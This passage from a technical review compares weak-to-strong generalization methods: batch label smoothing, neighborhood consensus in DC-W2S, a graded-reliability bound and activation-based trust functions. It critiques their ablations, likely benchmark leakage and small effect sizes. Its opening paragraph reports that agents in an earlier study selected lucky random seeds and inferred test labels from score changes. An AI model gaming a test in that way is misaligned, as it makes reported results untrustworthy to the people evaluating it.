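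The second score is neighborhood agreement, but Wen and colleagues give no result for the method without it, so its contribution is unknown. The probe may provide much of the same information. The figure of 0.75 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring unlimited times, which let them tune their methods on the test set. Wen and colleagues found agents selecting lucky random seeds and working out test labels from changes in the score, though they do not link either practice to Overlap Density specifically.

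EleutherAI dropped a tenth of the examples and Overlap Density dropped half, which may explain part of the difference between their results. But the tasks, the students and the other three scores also differed.

### Smoothing labels within a batch

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* keeps every example and slightly changes its label. The student is Qwen-14B, and the tasks come from three question datasets: SciQ (science), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (everyday situations). In the multiple-choice sets, each example pairs a question with a proposed answer, which the student classifies as correct or incorrect.

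The method first trains a classifier to estimate the probability that Qwen-14B can answer a question itself. This requires true labels, which come from ARC, a separate set of science questions. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on Qwen-14B's own answer. Otherwise it trains on a smoothed weak label:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels in the batch

Each label is a probability between 0 and 1, and smoothing takes a weighted average of these labels. The weights come from the dot products between final-layer embeddings, so similar examples count more. Some of the labels in the average are Qwen-14B's answers, so smoothing also spreads the strong model's knowledge to questions that have only weak labels.

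The researchers removed each part in turn, using a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the weak supervisor. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Weak supervisor) | 83.80 | 78.92 | 79.13 |
| Weak labels, unchanged | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |
| Smoothing, without the strong model's answers | 89.86 | 82.28 | 81.36 |
| The strong model's answers, without smoothing | 90.23 | 83.11 | 83.12 |
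| Both | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 |
| True labels | 93.40 | 89.91 | 89.72 |

Removing smoothing from the full method lowered accuracy by 0.37, 0.28 and 0.73 points, while removing the strong model's own answers lowered it by two to four times as much. The 0.37-point drop is about four answers in a thousand, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

The formula is likely to have a small effect because it gives the neighbors a weight of only 0.1. In the four-review example, the odd label changed only when that weight exceeded 0.6. Suppose the weak label is 0.3, meaning "probably incorrect", and every neighbor has the label 1. The new label is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, which is still "probably incorrect". Even unanimous neighbors can reverse a label only if it started between 0.44 and 0.56, where the weak supervisor was nearly undecided.

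The neighbors aren't very near either, because the method appears to look for them only within the current batch of 32 examples. In a training set of 10,000, the closest of 31 random examples is on average only about the 300th nearest. The average also includes the example itself, which is always its own closest match. If the embeddings have length 1 and the other 31 examples all have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the example, it gets 19% of the weight. If the similarity is 0.5, it gets 83%, and the other examples determine less than 2% of the new label.

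The row without the strong model's answers is the cleanest test of smoothing over neighbors, because the neighbors have only weak labels. Compared with unchanged weak labels, smoothing added 1.8 points on SciQ, 1.4 on BoolQ and nothing on CosmosQA. These gains are surprisingly large for such a mild change, and they may not come from the neighbors. The classes are roughly balanced, so averaging over unrelated examples would amount to label smoothing, which did nearly as well as neighbors in the tests of NCR. Replacing the neighbors with random examples from the batch would show whether the neighbors matter, but the study doesn't test this.

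The embeddings apparently come from the student while it trains, so the method is again partly circular. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) measured an extreme case in image classifiers that had fitted their wrong labels. For a mislabeled photo, the nearest class other than the labeled one was the true class at most 8% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this was always worse than guessing. Qwen-14B trained for only two passes, so its features had probably changed much less.

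### Neighbors on which the supervisors agree

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses neighbors to judge labels for individual steps of reasoning. The reasoning is about genes, for example whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell changes the activity of another. Qwen3-4B wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning with 4.2 million steps in total. The student, another copy of Qwen3-4B, learned to score each step as correct or incorrect.

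Each step received six weak labels. Qwen3-32B judged the step three times, each time with different background information in the prompt. Three smaller Qwen3 models each continued the reasoning from that step eight times, and each model's label depended on how often it reached the correct final answer. The majority vote among the six labels became the training label.

"Weak" has an unusual meaning here, because the 32B judge is eight times the student's size and all six labels used the true final answer, which the judge saw in its prompt. In real weak-to-strong supervision, nobody has that answer. The judge's size seems to matter little, since labels from a 4B judge produced an equally good student. The true answers may matter much more, but Chan and colleagues didn't test labels made without them.

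The method computes two scores per step. Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the six labels, so it is 1 if all agree and 0.75 if they split evenly. Neighborhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 nearest steps, so it measures how much the supervisors agree with each other on similar steps. Unlike neighborhood agreement, it doesn't compare the step's label with its neighbors' labels. If all six supervisors call a step correct and all six call each of its 20 neighbors incorrect, the step's neighborhood consensus is 1, while its neighborhood agreement is 0.

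DC-W2S finds neighbors with embeddings from MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, rather than from the student, Qwen3-4B. It therefore can't show whether Qwen3-4B's own embeddings would have worked.

Cutoffs on the two scores divide the steps into four groups. Chan and colleagues trained students on each group's labels alone, then had each student pick the best of eight solutions to every question. The table gives the F1 of the chosen answers, in percent, for a cell type that was not in the training data.

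| Group | Supervisors agree on the step | Supervisors agree on its neighbors | Group alone | Group plus P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | Yes | 63.4 | |
| P2 | Yes | No | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| P3 | No | Yes | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| P4 | No | No | 52.4 | 64.2 |

High neighborhood consensus was associated with better results both when the supervisors agreed on the step (P1 against P2) and when they disagreed (P3 against P4). But P1 contains about 62% of all step labels in the main test, so some of its advantage over P2 may come from having more data. When another group was added to P1 for training, the choice of group hardly mattered, and even P4 helped as much as P2.

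The student scored 64.0% when trained on every label, and nearly as high when trained on P1 alone. The policy model's single best guess scored 53.2%, so training on any reasonable set of labels mattered far more than choosing among them.

In another test, training on 100,000 chains gave 64.5%, slightly more than training on all 351,000. Chan and colleagues chose the chains to try to get equal numbers of steps from the four groups, which gives P2, P3 and P4 a larger share than they have in the full data. The result is evidence that variety in the training set helps, but it doesn't show that discarding doubtful labels does. They don't appear to report results for a random sample of 100,000 chains, which would be a useful comparison.

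### Choosing neighbors by gene

The experiments with different embeddings test more directly how neighbor methods depend on representation. A step stating that losing one gene slows the production of another can be true for one pair of genes and false for another pair. MiniLM would place the two versions close together because their wording is nearly the same. Chan and colleagues therefore also tried keeping only neighbors about similar genes, and compared several gene embeddings. These included ESM, which represents the proteins that genes encode; CellProfiler, which represents how cells look when a gene is suppressed; and embeddings from networks of known gene relationships.

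With text similarity alone, P4 sometimes produced a better student than P3, so in those cases the neighborhood score ranked the disputed steps in the wrong order. P3 generally became more useful with ESM or CellProfiler. The choice of embedding mattered most for predicting whether a gene's activity changes at all in the new type of cell, and little for predicting the direction of a change, possibly because words like "activates" and "inhibits" already indicate the direction.

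These results fit the idea that an embedding helps judge labels only if it represents what makes them right or wrong. They don't show that a stronger language model's embeddings would represent this, because the helpful embeddings came from specialized biological data.

The advantage of the selected data also depended on the test. When a different model, RBIO1, wrote the candidate solutions, training on the full dataset gave 70.6% accuracy on the new cell type, against 69.7% for the 100,000 chains chosen with ESM and 68.4% for those chosen with CellProfiler. On questions about how genetic variants lead to disease, the selected sets scored higher, at 89.1% and 88.9% against 87.4% for the full dataset. But on these questions the groups did not rank as expected. With ESM neighbors, a student trained only on P4, supposedly the worst group, scored 89.5%, while one trained only on P1 scored 86.1%.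 The reported accuracies are consistent with a test of 290 questions, which would give each a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could account for much of the difference between these scores.

### A theorem for labels of graded reliability

Chan and colleagues also extend the expansion theorem to labels that are each right with some probability. A label with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a correct label and 0.2 of a wrong one. Let α be the overall share of wrong labels, D the share of steps where the student disagrees with its training label, R the share where it is not robust, and c the expansion. The bound is

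student's error ≤ (D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αR) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα)

Suppose α = 0.3, c = 0.8 and D = 0.3. If the student is robust everywhere, its error is at most 18%. If it is not robust on 10% of steps, the bound rises to 29%, barely below the error rate of the labels. (The paper's definition of c and its proof don't quite match. The bound follows if c compares shares of the correct and wrong labels, as in the original theorem.)

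The theorem assumes that the reliability probabilities are accurate and that a robust step's neighbors have the same true label. The second assumption is doubtful when neighboring texts are about different genes. Chan and colleagues report no measurements of c or of either assumption, so the bound doesn't predict how well their student should do.

### Reading reliability from the weak model

The weak model itself provides another signal, and here researchers did measure label accuracy. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) groups weak labels by the entropy of the weak model's answers, reports each group's accuracy, and finds that filtering by entropy improves the student. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) keeps the questions that the weak model answers consistently, and the kept labels are more accurate when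 the consistency cutoff is higher. It then has the finetuned strong model answer the discarded questions so the student can still learn from them.

A model can be confidently wrong, so the trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues use its activations instead of its stated confidence. In one test, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters answered math problems to supervise Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trust function had been trained on GSM8K, a set of easier problems with known answers, and it selected 500 of about 7,500 new problems. Training on Gemma's answers to those 500 raised Llama's accuracy from 45.8% to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with true answers. Training on randomly chosen Gemma answers lowered it to 43.0%, and choosing them by Gemma's confidence lowered it to 41.3%.

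The results on multiple-choice questions look even better, but they may be inflated. The trust function was trained on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, then used to rank a small Qwen model's answers on five other benchmarks. Its AUROC was at least 0.997 on OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC, but only 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. The paper mentions 100,000 examples, which matches the size of MMLU's auxiliary training set, and that set contains training questions from OpenBookQA and ARC. The trust function was therefore probably trained on the correct answers to many of the questions on which it did almost perfectly. The 13-billion-parameter student's average accuracy comes from the same five benchmarks, so it is probably inflated too.

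A chess experiment avoids this problem and also tests whether filters help only by choosing easy examples, a concern that applies to neighbor checks too. The trust function favored easier puzzles, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained other students on random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, matching the difficulty recovered most of the gain. Accuracy was 22.1% with ordinary random selection, 24.8% with matched difficulty and 25.4% with the trust function. For a student with 14 billion parameters, matching the difficulty didn't help. Accuracy was 38.1% with ordinary random selection, 35.9% with matched difficulty and 44.1% with the trust function, so the benefit at that size must have come from something else, such as more accurate labels.

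The main drawback of a trust function is that it needs labeled data. On chess, its AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labeled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The labels also have to come from a similar task. A trust function trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, close to guessing. Neighborhood agreement needs no such data, but a trust function might catch mistakes that neighbors share. Even if a weak model takes every sarcastic review literally, its activations might differ between sarcastic and sincere praise. A trust function could use that difference if its training data included similar mistakes.
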